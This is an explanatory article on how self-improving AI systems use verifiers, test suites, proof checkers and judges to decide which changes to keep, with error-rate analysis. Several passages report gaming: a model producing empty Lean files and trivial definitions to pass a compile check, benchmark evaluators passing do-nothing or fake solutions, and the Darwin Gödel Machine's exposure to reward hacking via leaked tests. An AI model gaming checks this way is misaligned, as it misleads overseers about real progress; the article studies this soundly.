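# Verifiers, regression guards and held-out evaluation in self-improving AI systems

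## How a self-improving system decides which changes to keep

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself and keeps the changes that seem to make it better. It may change its written instructions, its tools, its program code, or the numerical weights of the language model at its centre. Programmers have always done this by hand, editing a system, testing it, and then keeping or reverting the edit. In a self-improving system, a model writes the edit and an automatic check determines whether it is kept, so the cycle can run many times without a person reading each change. If the check lets through a useless or harmful change, the next round builds on it.

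### The loop, step by step

A well-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own source code. It starts with only a language model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and automatic tests mark each attempt. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a failed attempt and proposes one feature that might help, written as a software issue. The agent implements that feature in its own code. The tests then mark the edited agent on the programming tasks, and the system decides what to do with it before starting again.

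Most systems of this kind share the same parts under different names. The *proposer* suggests a change (in the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 and the agent share this role). The *candidate* is the changed version, and the *incumbent* is the current version it would replace. A *verifier* is anything that returns a verdict on an output or a candidate, such as a proof checker, a test suite, another model acting as judge, or a person. The *acceptance rule*, or gate, turns those verdicts into a decision to keep or discard the candidate. A very simple rule would keep the candidate whenever it solves more tasks than the incumbent. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, divides the same cycle into diagnosing, proposing, evaluating and integrating.

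The verifier does more than police the loop. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ended up writing the evaluator into their definition of self-improvement, because "better" has no meaning in these systems except better according to some evaluator. (They reserve "verifier" for checks with a soundness guarantee and call the others judges; in the wider sense a judge is a verifier too.)

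### Three things that can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as two parts, the model's weights and the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. Many researchers call the second part the *harness*. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only its harness, while its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays frozen. Harness edits are quick to make, and a person can read and undo them.

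Changing the weights requires training, usually on data that the system generated. In STaR, the model writes many worked solutions, a filter keeps those that reach the correct answer, the model trains on them, and the process repeats. The verifier acts earlier here than in the Darwin Gödel Machine because it passes or fails individual training examples. Training combines the effects of these decisions in the new weights, so the effect of one wrong decision is much harder to find and remove than a bad line of code.

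The improvement procedure can change too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, suggestions come from a fixed, handwritten prompt that the agent cannot edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction by combining the part that solves tasks and the part that writes modifications into one program, all of which the system may rewrite. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* treats this ability as the boundary between the third and fourth of its five levels of self-improvement. The main *Hyperagents* experiments still did not let the system change the evaluation or how agents were chosen for modification. The design in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts the evaluator, access to the test data and the record of past tests in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite, and requires separate justification for any change to that layer.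 Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed measures improvement against a fixed, outside evaluator.

### From proof to tests

The idea of a machine that checks its own rewrites is much older than language models, and the original version set a far stricter standard than current systems do. The machine in Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial program, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function, typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime. It searches for pairs of a rewriting program and a proof, and executes a rewrite only once it has proved that rewriting now brings higher utility than leaving the code alone, which includes continuing to search for something better. Relative to its axioms, the machine never approves a bad change, but Schmidhuber pointed out that it must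 ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, either because no proof exists or because time and memory run out first. For agents built on language models, practically no improvement can be proved. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the example of a testing tool, which seems obviously useful to a coding agent but may confuse one whose model or task does not suit it. The axioms can include probabilities, as Wu and colleagues note, but nobody can supply an adequate formal model of the learning system and a proof to go with it. Current systems instead run the candidate on tasks and count successes. This is feasible, but the result covers only the tasks in the test, has a margin of error, and does not show how the change will affect the rest of the search.

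Looser schemes also existed before the Gödel machine. Ren and colleagues describe one from the 1990s, the success-story algorithm, which used backtracking to undo self-modifications and keep long-run reward accelerating. They also describe EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who acted as the verifier by interpreting the output and pruning unproductive rules.

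### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system that keeps an archive of agents, rather than a single incumbent that is replaced whenever a candidate beats it. Whatever its benchmark score, a new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase. In the main experiment, 51.3% of the generated agents had this basic ability, so about half of all self-modifications produced an agent too broken to continue.

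The score matters at the next step, when the system picks which archived agent will modify itself. Each agent has a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children, and its chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children yet gets a weight of 0.5, against roughly 0.05 for one that solves a fifth. After nine working children the stronger agent has dropped to 0.05 as well. Strong agents therefore get more turns, neglected ones catch up, and no agent's chance falls to zero unless it already has a perfect score.

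This tolerance exists because a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later. The best agent's ancestry includes two such dips, at iterations 4 and 56. The full system reached a best score of 50.0%, compared with 23.0% for a variant that had no archive and always modified the latest working version, and 39.7% for one that always modified the top scorer. The direction of these results is plausible, but their size is less certain because the paper reports repeat runs only for Polyglot, a second, cheaper benchmark.

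### How it measured its candidates

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks based on real issues from open-source Python projects, from which people had removed the unsolvable ones. The agent received the code and a description of the issue, and had to edit the code to resolve it. The verifier was a set of tests that the agent could not see while it worked, and the agent's score was the share of tasks on which it passed them.

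Running an agent on 60 such tasks cost about $350, so the authors tested in stages. Every new agent first attempted 10 tasks, enough to show whether it could still edit code. Those that could went on to another 50. An agent that solved more than 40% of the 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted 140 more, for a total of 200. The 40% threshold was a rule of thumb based on the noise in preliminary runs.

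The run lasted 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, and took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. An agent designed by people and built on the same model solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. It was the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025. The changes behind the rise are the kind a competent engineer might make. The agent gained the ability to view a file by line range and to replace a single string instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began to reject its own patch and try again if the patch was empty or changed only test files.

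The system did not check whether a child was better than its parent, or whether it had lost the ability to solve tasks that the parent could solve (a *regression*). It also used no statistical test to distinguish real differences in score from chance. The tests covered only resolving issues, and the authors acknowledge that a loop that optimises a benchmark could amplify faults in areas the benchmark leaves out, including safety and robustness.

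A subtler gap is that the score does not test whether an agent that codes better is also better at improving itself. The paper openly assumes this, which is reasonable as long as self-improvement consists of coding. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a later system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine was a response to a mismatch between coding performance and the ability to self-improve, and it rates an agent on the performance of its whole line of descendants. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) lists other successors, including one that combines agents from different branches of the search. Another, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves a reviewer agent together with the coding agent, so part of the evaluation also changes.

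### True quality and measured score

What a loop should care about is how well a system does across all the tasks it is meant for. What it sees is a score on the few it tried. Wu and colleagues write the first quantity as

U(s) = E[r(s, Z)],

the expected score r of system s on a task Z drawn from a stated distribution. A candidate c is a real improvement on the incumbent s if U(c) − U(s) is greater than zero. Keeping a candidate when the difference is zero or negative is a *false accept*, and discarding one when it is positive is a *false reject*. The same terms apply to single outputs: a verifier that approves a wrong answer commits a false accept, and one that refuses a correct answer a false reject.

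The definition can be applied only once someone specifies the distribution of tasks. All 200 of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench tasks come from three projects, about three quarters of them from the web framework Django. An agent may have improved on those tasks, on Python maintenance in general, or on programming as a whole, and each claim needs its own evidence.

How the loop has used the tasks also matters. A *development set* consists of tasks whose results the proposer or the acceptance rule uses during the run. A *held-out set* is hidden from the proposer, but the loop still uses it if its scores decide which candidates survive. An *audit set* influences no decision in the run and is used only to measure the result. Wu and colleagues use a similar division in their procedure. They screen candidates on development data, use fresh observations to decide on adoption, and then run a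 held-out audit.

By these definitions the 50.0% is a development score, because scores on the 200 tasks guided the search and the proposer received records of failed attempts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested the winning agent on Polyglot, which was not used in that run, and it beat the starting agent there too. The Polyglot result is better evidence of a general gain than the 50.0%, though the gain it shows is smaller.

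### How a measured gain can be spurious

The verifier may be wrong. A test suite checks the behaviour its writers thought of, so a faulty patch can pass, and a correct patch that solves the problem in an unexpected way can fail. Filters for training data have the same weakness. When a filter checks only the final answer, as in STaR, it keeps solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the model trains on them. Adding more tasks whose tests share the fault makes the measured score more precise but does not correct the error.

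Luck is a separate problem, and testing on more tasks does reduce it. For an agent with a true success rate of 40%, the standard error of its score is about 15 percentage points on 10 randomly drawn tasks, 6 on 60 and 3.5 on 200. Selecting the top scorer makes the error larger. If forty candidates all have a true success rate of 40% and each attempts its own random draw of 60 tasks, the best will score about 54% on average, and a loop that keeps it will record a gain of about 14 points where none exists. Giving every candidate the same tasks, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, removes some of this scatter because no candidate gets an easier set. Luck is not a credible explanation for a rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, but it could well explain why one archived agent ranked a few points above another, and those rankings influenced the search.

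Finally, a system can raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. This can happen even when the verifier applies its rules correctly and the score holds up over repeated tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine was vulnerable to this. The agent could not see the private tests while solving a task, but the prompt for o1, the model that suggested improvements, included them, so a suggestion could in principle have carried answers into the agent's code. The prompt did ask for general improvements rather than fixes for a specific issue. Zhang, Hu and colleagues recognised the risk, read through logs and code changes by hand, and found no sign of hard-coded solutions. Manual reading is feasible for a run of 80 agents, but the acceptance rule required only that an agent compile and be able to edit code, so it would have accepted an agent with hard-coded solutions.

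## Kinds of verifier and how their errors are measured

A verifier's error rate depends heavily on the evidence available to it. Chen and colleagues rank four kinds of verifier from most to least reliable: proof checkers, which check a proof against a formal statement; test suites, which run the candidate and record what happens; judges, which read the output; and models that rate their own confidence, which use no external evidence. The less reliable kinds cover more tasks, because a model can always report its confidence, while very few tasks come with a formal statement of success.

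### Proof checkers

A proof checker takes a formal statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. For a program, the statement is a specification, which typically sets a condition on the inputs and another that the output must then meet. Bugs aside, the checker never accepts an invalid proof, and a proof covers every permitted input, which no test suite can do. However, the checker does not check whether the statement expresses what its author meant.

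Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, built a proof checker into a system that writes and improves its own agents. A language model writes agent programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the user supplies an input condition Φ and an output condition Ψ. The system keeps a program f only if the verifier proves that

for every input x, Φ(x) implies Ψ(x, f(x)).

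A program that calls a language model is normally impossible to prove correct, because the model may return anything. SEVerA therefore puts a guard around each call. The guard samples up to five outputs and returns the first that meets a condition attached to that call. If none does, the output comes from a simple fallback program that the verifier has already proved meets the condition. The proof holds for any model weights, so later training cannot invalidate it.

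One of the experiments shows how much the result depends on the specification. The task was to add annotations to a Dafny program so that the verifier could prove it correct. Without SEVerA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a program that verified on 76.8% of the HumanEvalDafny benchmark, but it both verified and left the original code unchanged on only 73.7%. In the cases that make up the difference, the model had altered the code, so the proof was correct but applied to the wrong program. Banerjee and colleagues added "change nothing except annotations" to the specification, and the full system then reached 97.0% on the test tasks with no violations.

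The guarantee covers only the properties that someone wrote down. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, SEVerA's agents never broke the formal policy rules, but they resolved only 52.6% of the customers' requests. The proofs also depend on axioms about library functions, which Banerjee and colleagues assume without checking. One axiom in their worked example, as printed, is that for any x up to 1, raising x to a higher power never gives a larger result. This is true between 0 and 1 but false for −2, whose square is 4. The error is harmless there because the example excludes negative inputs, but the system would not catch it in a case where it mattered.

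In mathematics, a formal statement can also fail to match its intended meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example *Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum*. This means that there is one point x where the function's value is at least as high as at every point y. Reversing the order, so that for every y there is some x with a value at least as high, makes the statement trivial, because x can be y. A proof checker will accept a proof of the trivial version, and a training loop could count the problem as solved.

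Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such defects in five benchmarks written for Lean, a widely used proof assistant. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, which together contain about 10,000 problems. Many versions overlap, so these figures don't give an error rate. They had mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem, for 398 of the findings. In one problem, the formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period of a sequence. Zero trivially counts as a period, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion followed from them. The paper also describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that allowed one proof command to report success without the usual check. The bug appeared in at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

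The problem gets worse when a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a project in which success meant producing a Lean file that compiled. All five files in the first run were empty. When the rule changed to require at least one substantive declaration, the model produced a definition that set the mathematical concept equal to "true". After another fix, it wrote a proper definition but left out the theorem. Syntax checks cannot settle whether a formal statement matches its original. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to check this. One translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the original request, and the other judges whether the two express the same guarantee. A loop that uses a proof checker for the proof and a judge for the statement can be no more reliable overall than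 the judge.

### Tests and other execution feedback

A test suite runs the candidate's program or inspects the files and databases an agent leaves behind, and usually returns pass or fail. The verdict covers only the behaviour the tests exercise.

The gap between what an evaluator checks and what the task requires can be large. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the evaluation programs of several agent benchmarks and gives examples from one called Agents' Last Exam. In a data-processing task, the evaluator compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. In a survival-analysis task, the evaluator searches the agent's script for five text patterns without running the script. One line of code that never executes satisfies all five, and a solution that replaces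 the survival times with random numbers passes.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists the faults that led the company to revise SWE-bench, a set of software issues, into SWE-bench Verified. Some tests were so specific that they could reject correct fixes. Some issue descriptions had several reasonable readings, but the tests covered only one. Other tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. Formal specifications have a similar difficulty. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) mentions a problem that asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy without making clear whether a single-digit month is acceptable.

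### Learned and prompted judges

A judge is a model that reads an output and returns a score, a preference between two outputs, or a verdict on each item of a checklist. Developers train some judges specifically for this task, often on human ratings, and call them reward models. Other judges are ordinary language models with instructions. Unlike tests, judges can assess an essay or a conversation. Some judges score each step of an argument, so they may catch correct answers reached by bad reasoning, which a filter like STaR's lets through.

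Model judges are biased and limited by their own competence. Chen and colleagues cite work on the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena evaluations, which found about 80% agreement between a model judge and people. It also found that judges are influenced by the order of the answers and favour longer answers and their own output.

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same input. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses one model judge for all its tasks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested this judge on 500 of those tasks. When they gave it the same input twice, with random sampling turned off, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numerical errors of up to 5%, but it failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40.

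### The model's own confidence

The verifier that needs the fewest resources is the model itself. A system can use the probability the model assigned to its answer, or sample several answers and measure how often they agree. Both methods work on any task and need no outside information, but without that information neither can expose a mistake the model makes consistently. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of work by Tan and colleagues, training rewards tied to confidence give too much credit for the errors the model is most confident in.

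Asking the model to criticise its own work has a similar limit. In an experiment called the Mirror Loop, also described in the survey, models from three providers critiqued their own work for ten rounds with no outside feedback. The amount of new information fell by 55% over the rounds, and a single verification step in the third round raised it again. The study measured how much the outputs changed, not whether they were correct, so it is better evidence of stalling than of error.

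### Does self-improvement follow this ranking?

In their survey, Chen and colleagues claim that systems have improved themselves more where they had stronger verifiers. Their main examples with strong verifiers are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which evolve programs against automatic scoring and have produced new mathematical constructions and faster code for Google's infrastructure. Systems that write whole research papers have weaker verifiers. They have to rely on judges for qualities such as novelty, and the underlying code and data often support their claims less well than the papers suggest. Chen and colleagues describe the relationship as "a qualitative pattern" and state that it is not a measured law.

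The warning is justified because the survey compares different systems on different tasks, and tasks with strong verifiers differ in other ways too. Experiments in code and mathematics are fast and cheap, which attracts more researchers and allows more attempts. A direct test would run the same loop on the same tasks and vary only the verifier. The ranking also compares kinds of verifier, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether a particular test suite is good. A careful judge may well be more accurate than an evaluator that searches a script for five text patterns.

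### Counting a verifier's errors

The way to find out is to give the verifier candidates whose correctness is already known, and count its mistakes. Suppose someone assembles 100 candidate solutions, of which 20 are correct, and the verifier returns these invented results:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 12 | 8 (false rejects) | 20 |
| Wrong candidates | 4 (false accepts) | 76 | 80 |
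| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The verifier is right on 88 of the 100. This sounds good until one notices that a verifier that rejected everything would be right on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this sort. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The observed agreement, p_o, is the share of verdicts that match the true labels. The other term, p_e, is the agreement to expect if the verifier accepted the same number of candidates at random. To find it, multiply the share of candidates the verifier accepts by the share that are correct, multiply the share it rejects by the share that are wrong, and add the two products. For the table this gives 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.704, so κ = (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. Perfect agreement gives 1, the verifier that rejects everything gets 0, and one that does worse than chance gets a negative value.

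Kappa makes verifiers easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether they tend to accept wrong candidates or refuse correct ones. With 50 correct and 50 wrong candidates, a verifier whose only mistake is to accept 10 wrong ones has a kappa of 0.8, and so does a verifier whose only mistake is to refuse 10 correct ones. These errors affect a self-improving system quite differently, so both error rates are worth reporting alongside kappa. The verifier in the table above refuses 40% of correct candidates and accepts 5% of wrong ones, but wrong candidates are so common that they make up a quarter of everything it accepts. Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and wrong candidates, so values from different benchmarks are hard to compare directly.

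### Certifying a benchmark's own verifier

All this requires trustworthy labels. These usually come from a benchmark's own verifier, which may itself be wrong, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested official verifiers before using their verdicts as labels. Where a task came with a reference solution in the form of a patch or a list of actions, they derived other candidates from it. The verifier had to reject a candidate that did nothing, as well as near-misses that omitted one step or changed one value slightly. It also had to accept harmless variations, such as an extra step that only reads data.

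A task counts as certified if it passes these checks:

- The official verifier accepts the reference solution.
- It accepts some candidates and rejects others, which rules out a verifier that always gives the same verdict.
- If someone deletes one of its checks, at least one candidate reveals the loss.
- A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the candidate or the verifier is at fault.
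- Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

They ran all five checks on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but left out the deletion and repetition checks on two benchmarks of command-line tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its scientific counterpart, TB-Science 0.1. The table gives the faults they confirmed by running candidates against official verifiers that are ordinary programs.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
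|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 33 accept a near-miss; on 24 more, doing nothing passes the database check |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference patch with one block of changes missing |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept a damaged output that breaks a requirement |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 accept a damaged output that breaks a requirement |

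On the 33 τ²-bench tasks in the first group, the verifier caught only 53% of a task's near-misses on average, so an agent that skipped one required step had roughly an even chance of passing. On 23 of the 24 tasks in the second group, an agent that did nothing received full marks. In these tasks the right response leaves the database unchanged, and the verifier had no other requirement to check.

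Most of the official verifiers' faults were false accepts, partly because of the candidates used. Each SWE-bench Verified task had one correct candidate, the reference patch. The others were an empty patch and, usually, a copy of the reference patch with one of its added lines removed. The official tests came with the reference patch and can be expected to accept it. No candidate could reveal a test that rejects a different but equally correct patch, so the certification of 138 out of 140 tasks is weak evidence that the tests are fair. Zhang, Bai and colleagues treat certification as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy label.

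### The repeated repair of SWE-bench

SWE-bench illustrates how faults survive even expensive review. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how OpenAI commissioned professional developers to screen the original benchmark in 2024. Ninety-three developers took part, and three of them reviewed each task, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. They flagged 61.1% of the 1,699 tasks they screened because the tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the screened tasks and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

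A year later, researchers found that 26 of those 500 tasks had tests that accepted wrong patches. In February 2026, OpenAI published another audit, covering 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. (Zhang, Bai and colleagues also certified 138 tasks, but the matching number is a coincidence.) This percentage should not be applied to the whole benchmark, because the audited problems were chosen for being ones that models did badly on. It amounts to about 82 problems, so the audit found faults in at least 16% of the 500, but it doesn't show how many of the other 362 are faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

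The 2026 audit mostly concerns false rejects, while the 26 faulty tasks from the year before concern false accepts. Auditors tend to find tests that are too strict when they examine problems that models fail, and can only find tests that are too lenient when they damage working patches. A thorough audit therefore needs both wrong solutions that look right and correct solutions that look unusual. Zhang, Bai and colleagues note that SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, went through the same cycle of release, outside audit and repair as SWE-bench.

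Overly strict tests may have hidden some real improvements in systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which selected its agents on SWE-bench Verified. With such tests, even an agent that wrote a correct patch for every task would score below 100%.

### Verifiers that a model writes

Most tasks from real-world use have no verifier, and writing one by hand is slow, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues studied how well coding agents can write verifiers. The agent receives the task and the initial environment, and writes a program to pass or fail other agents' attempts, without seeing a reference solution or any of the attempts. They kept the model fixed (GLM-5.2) to isolate the effect of the harness, and ran it in seven existing harnesses and in their own, called Veritas. They then compared the resulting verifiers' verdicts with the official ones on certified candidates.

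Veritas adds three things to an existing harness, OpenCode. The first is a list of the evidence that the finished verifier will be able to read, with an instruction to prefer recorded facts over conversation. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, and only the database shows whether it did. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 domain rules, such as airline policies, that a task description may leave out. The third is a set of nine principles for writing verifiers, one of which is to use the loosest comparison that still separates correct answers from wrong ones.

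The scores below are a strict form of kappa that treats a missing verdict as a wrong one.

| Benchmark | Certified tasks | Range over seven plain harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

The wide range among the plain harnesses is the most convincing result, because they all used the same model. Part of that range comes from verifiers that were never produced or never ran. On Terminal-Bench, a harness called pi had the best kappa of any harness, 0.67, on the candidates it judged, but it gave no verdict on 67 of 189 and so scored only 0.05.

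Veritas's lead over the best plain harness is less secure. On τ²-bench the lead is 0.06, but two runs of that harness, Claude Code, differed by 0.08. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also designed Veritas on the same τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks they report scores for, so these are development scores. They added the two command-line benchmarks only after the design was final, so the leads of 0.07 to 0.08 there are better evidence, though they come from few tasks and single runs. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's own harness produced better verifiers than Veritas on all three execution-scored benchmarks with enough verdicts to compare.

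When the generated verifiers did return a verdict, their errors were mainly false rejects. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas rejected 97% of the candidates in which the agent had done nothing and 89% of the truncated or damaged ones that the official tests reject. But it accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, and the 7 missing verdicts explain little of this. One cause is that an agent writing a verifier without a reference solution may guess the answer. In a task about protein sequences, verifiers from two other harnesses required an exact match to an answer that the agent had worked out or guessed. These answers were wrong, so both verifiers rejected the only correct candidate. Extra checks can also cause false rejects. Without the authoring principles, Veritas wrote more checks on τ²-bench and rejected more correct candidates, and its kappa fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

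### How Veritas was improved

Zhang, Bai and colleagues also used a self-improvement loop on Veritas itself. In each of 32 rounds, a model or the researchers proposed one edit to the harness. An automatic filter rejected edits that named a particular task or benchmark, or were otherwise likely to fit individual tasks. The loop then ran the edited harness and kept only the four edits that made the harness's verifiers agree better with the official labels on a validation set.

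The rule for keeping an edit changed twice. In rounds 1 to 11, a model proposed the edits, and one could pass if average agreement rose, no benchmark got worse and the regression checks passed, with no test of whether the gain was due to chance. Two edits passed, both new authoring principles, including the one about loose comparisons. In rounds 12 to 25, the researchers designed the edits, and an edit's gain had to exceed the noise on a benchmark and appear again in a second run. Two more passed, each for a single benchmark that does not appear in the main results. In the last seven rounds, an edit needed a statistically significant gain and a confirming run, and none passed.

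So the only two edits from the loop that affect the scores in the table were accepted under the weakest rule. The researchers added other parts of the design by hand after the loop had finished, including the rule that recorded facts take precedence over conversation. The loop had tested an earlier version of the evidence list, which forced the agent to declare what each check would read, but that version failed the final acceptance rule. The episode is better evidence of how hard it is to improve a verifier automatically than of how well such a loop can work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues have not yet put their generated verifiers inside a loop that improves an agent, so it is still unknown whether higher agreement with official labels produces better agents.

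## What wrong verdicts do to a self-improvement loop

The harm a verifier's mistakes do depends on its error rates, on how often the proposals it judges are good, and on whether the loop uses its verdicts to decide whether to keep a change, to pick one answer out of many, or to train a model.

### How many accepted changes are real

Consider a loop that keeps every change its verifier accepts. Let g be the share of proposals that are good, t the share of good proposals that the verifier accepts, and f the share of bad proposals that it accepts (the false-accept rate). Out of all proposals, a share gt is good and passes, and a share (1 − g)f is bad and passes. The share of accepted changes that are real improvements is therefore

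R = gt / (gt + (1 − g)f).

Suppose 10% of proposals are good and the verifier accepts 80% of those. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts 8 good ones on average. If its false-accept rate is 5%, it also accepts 4.5 of the 90 bad ones, so R, the share of accepted proposals that are good, is 8/12.5, or 64%. If the rate is 40%, it accepts 36 bad ones, and R falls to 8/44, or 18%.

The same formula can be written in terms of odds:

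R / (1 − R) = g / (1 − g) × t / f.

The verifier multiplies the odds that a change is good by t/f, which is 16 in the first loop and 2 in the second. Making the verifier stricter so that both t and f halve leaves R unchanged and slows the loop.

Suppose that each good change adds 2 points to the system's true score and each bad one subtracts 1 point. Over 100 proposals, the first loop gains 16 points from good changes and loses 4.5 to bad ones, for a net gain of 11.5. The second also gains 16 but loses 36, so it ends up 20 points worse than it started, even though its verifier is twice as likely to accept a good change as a bad one. With these values, the loop breaks even at a false-accept rate of about 18%.

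This sum assumes that each change has the same effect whatever else the loop has kept. In practice, two prompt edits that each help alone may contradict each other, and a faulty tool can spoil every later change that relies on it. The sum also assumes that the loop never removes a bad change and that g, t and f stay constant. But g probably falls over time, because a proposer is likely to find the easy improvements first. If only 2% of proposals are good, the 5% verifier accepts 1.6 good changes and 4.9 bad ones per 100, and the loop loses 1.7 points. A loop that worked well early on can therefore start to make the system worse, even if its verifier is as accurate as before.

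False rejects usually do less harm than false accepts. If the first verifier accepted only 40% of good changes, the loop would still gain 3.5 points, and the proposer might suggest the rejected changes again later. But a stricter rule can also reduce the gain. Accepting 40% of good changes and 1% of bad ones raises R to 82% but lowers the gain per 100 proposals from the original 11.5 points to 7.1. Such a rule makes sense if proposals are easy to generate or bad changes are very harmful.

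### Drawing more samples

Many systems also use a verifier to choose among answers. They draw several candidates for a task and submit one that passes, and some of them then train on the answers they selected. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success for a system that draws N candidates and submits a random one of those accepted:

S = R × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here g is the chance that a single candidate is correct, R is the same expression as before, and s = gt + (1 − g)f is the chance that a candidate passes. The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows, so success rises towards R. With the first loop's numbers, success is 8% with one sample, 47% with ten and 64% with fifty, and more samples don't raise it further. At least one of the fifty samples is correct 99.5% of the time, but the verifier can't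 reliably pick it out. If the verifier never made a false accept, R would be 100% whatever its false-reject rate, and success would approach 100% as N grows. The formula applies to one task at a time and assumes that samples are independent given the task. Harder tasks have a smaller g and therefore a lower R.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had already measured such ceilings in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests to two older benchmarks of short Python tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether solutions were correct, with at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For many of the weaker models, solutions that passed were correct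 less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so unlimited resampling could not close the gap. The true ceilings may be lower, since the extended tests can also miss bugs.

More sampling can even do harm if wrong answers are penalized. Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct solution, deducted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no solution passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even though the calculation assumed computing cost nothing. This happens because easy tasks produce a passing solution within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where the first solution to pass is more likely to be wrong. A self-improving system that keeps retrying its failures would presumably have the same problem.

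False rejects matter most when there are few samples. In one of Iyengar's tests, a coding agent attempted issues from SWE-bench Verified and a language model scored its patches. With a single attempt per issue, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

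One remedy is to check each candidate several times and take the majority verdict. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, shows that if the verifier is right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, and its errors are independent from one check to the next, the majority of N checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). With 55 checks, that is below 5%. Drawing new candidates does not reduce errors in this way, because each new wrong candidate is another chance for a false accept.

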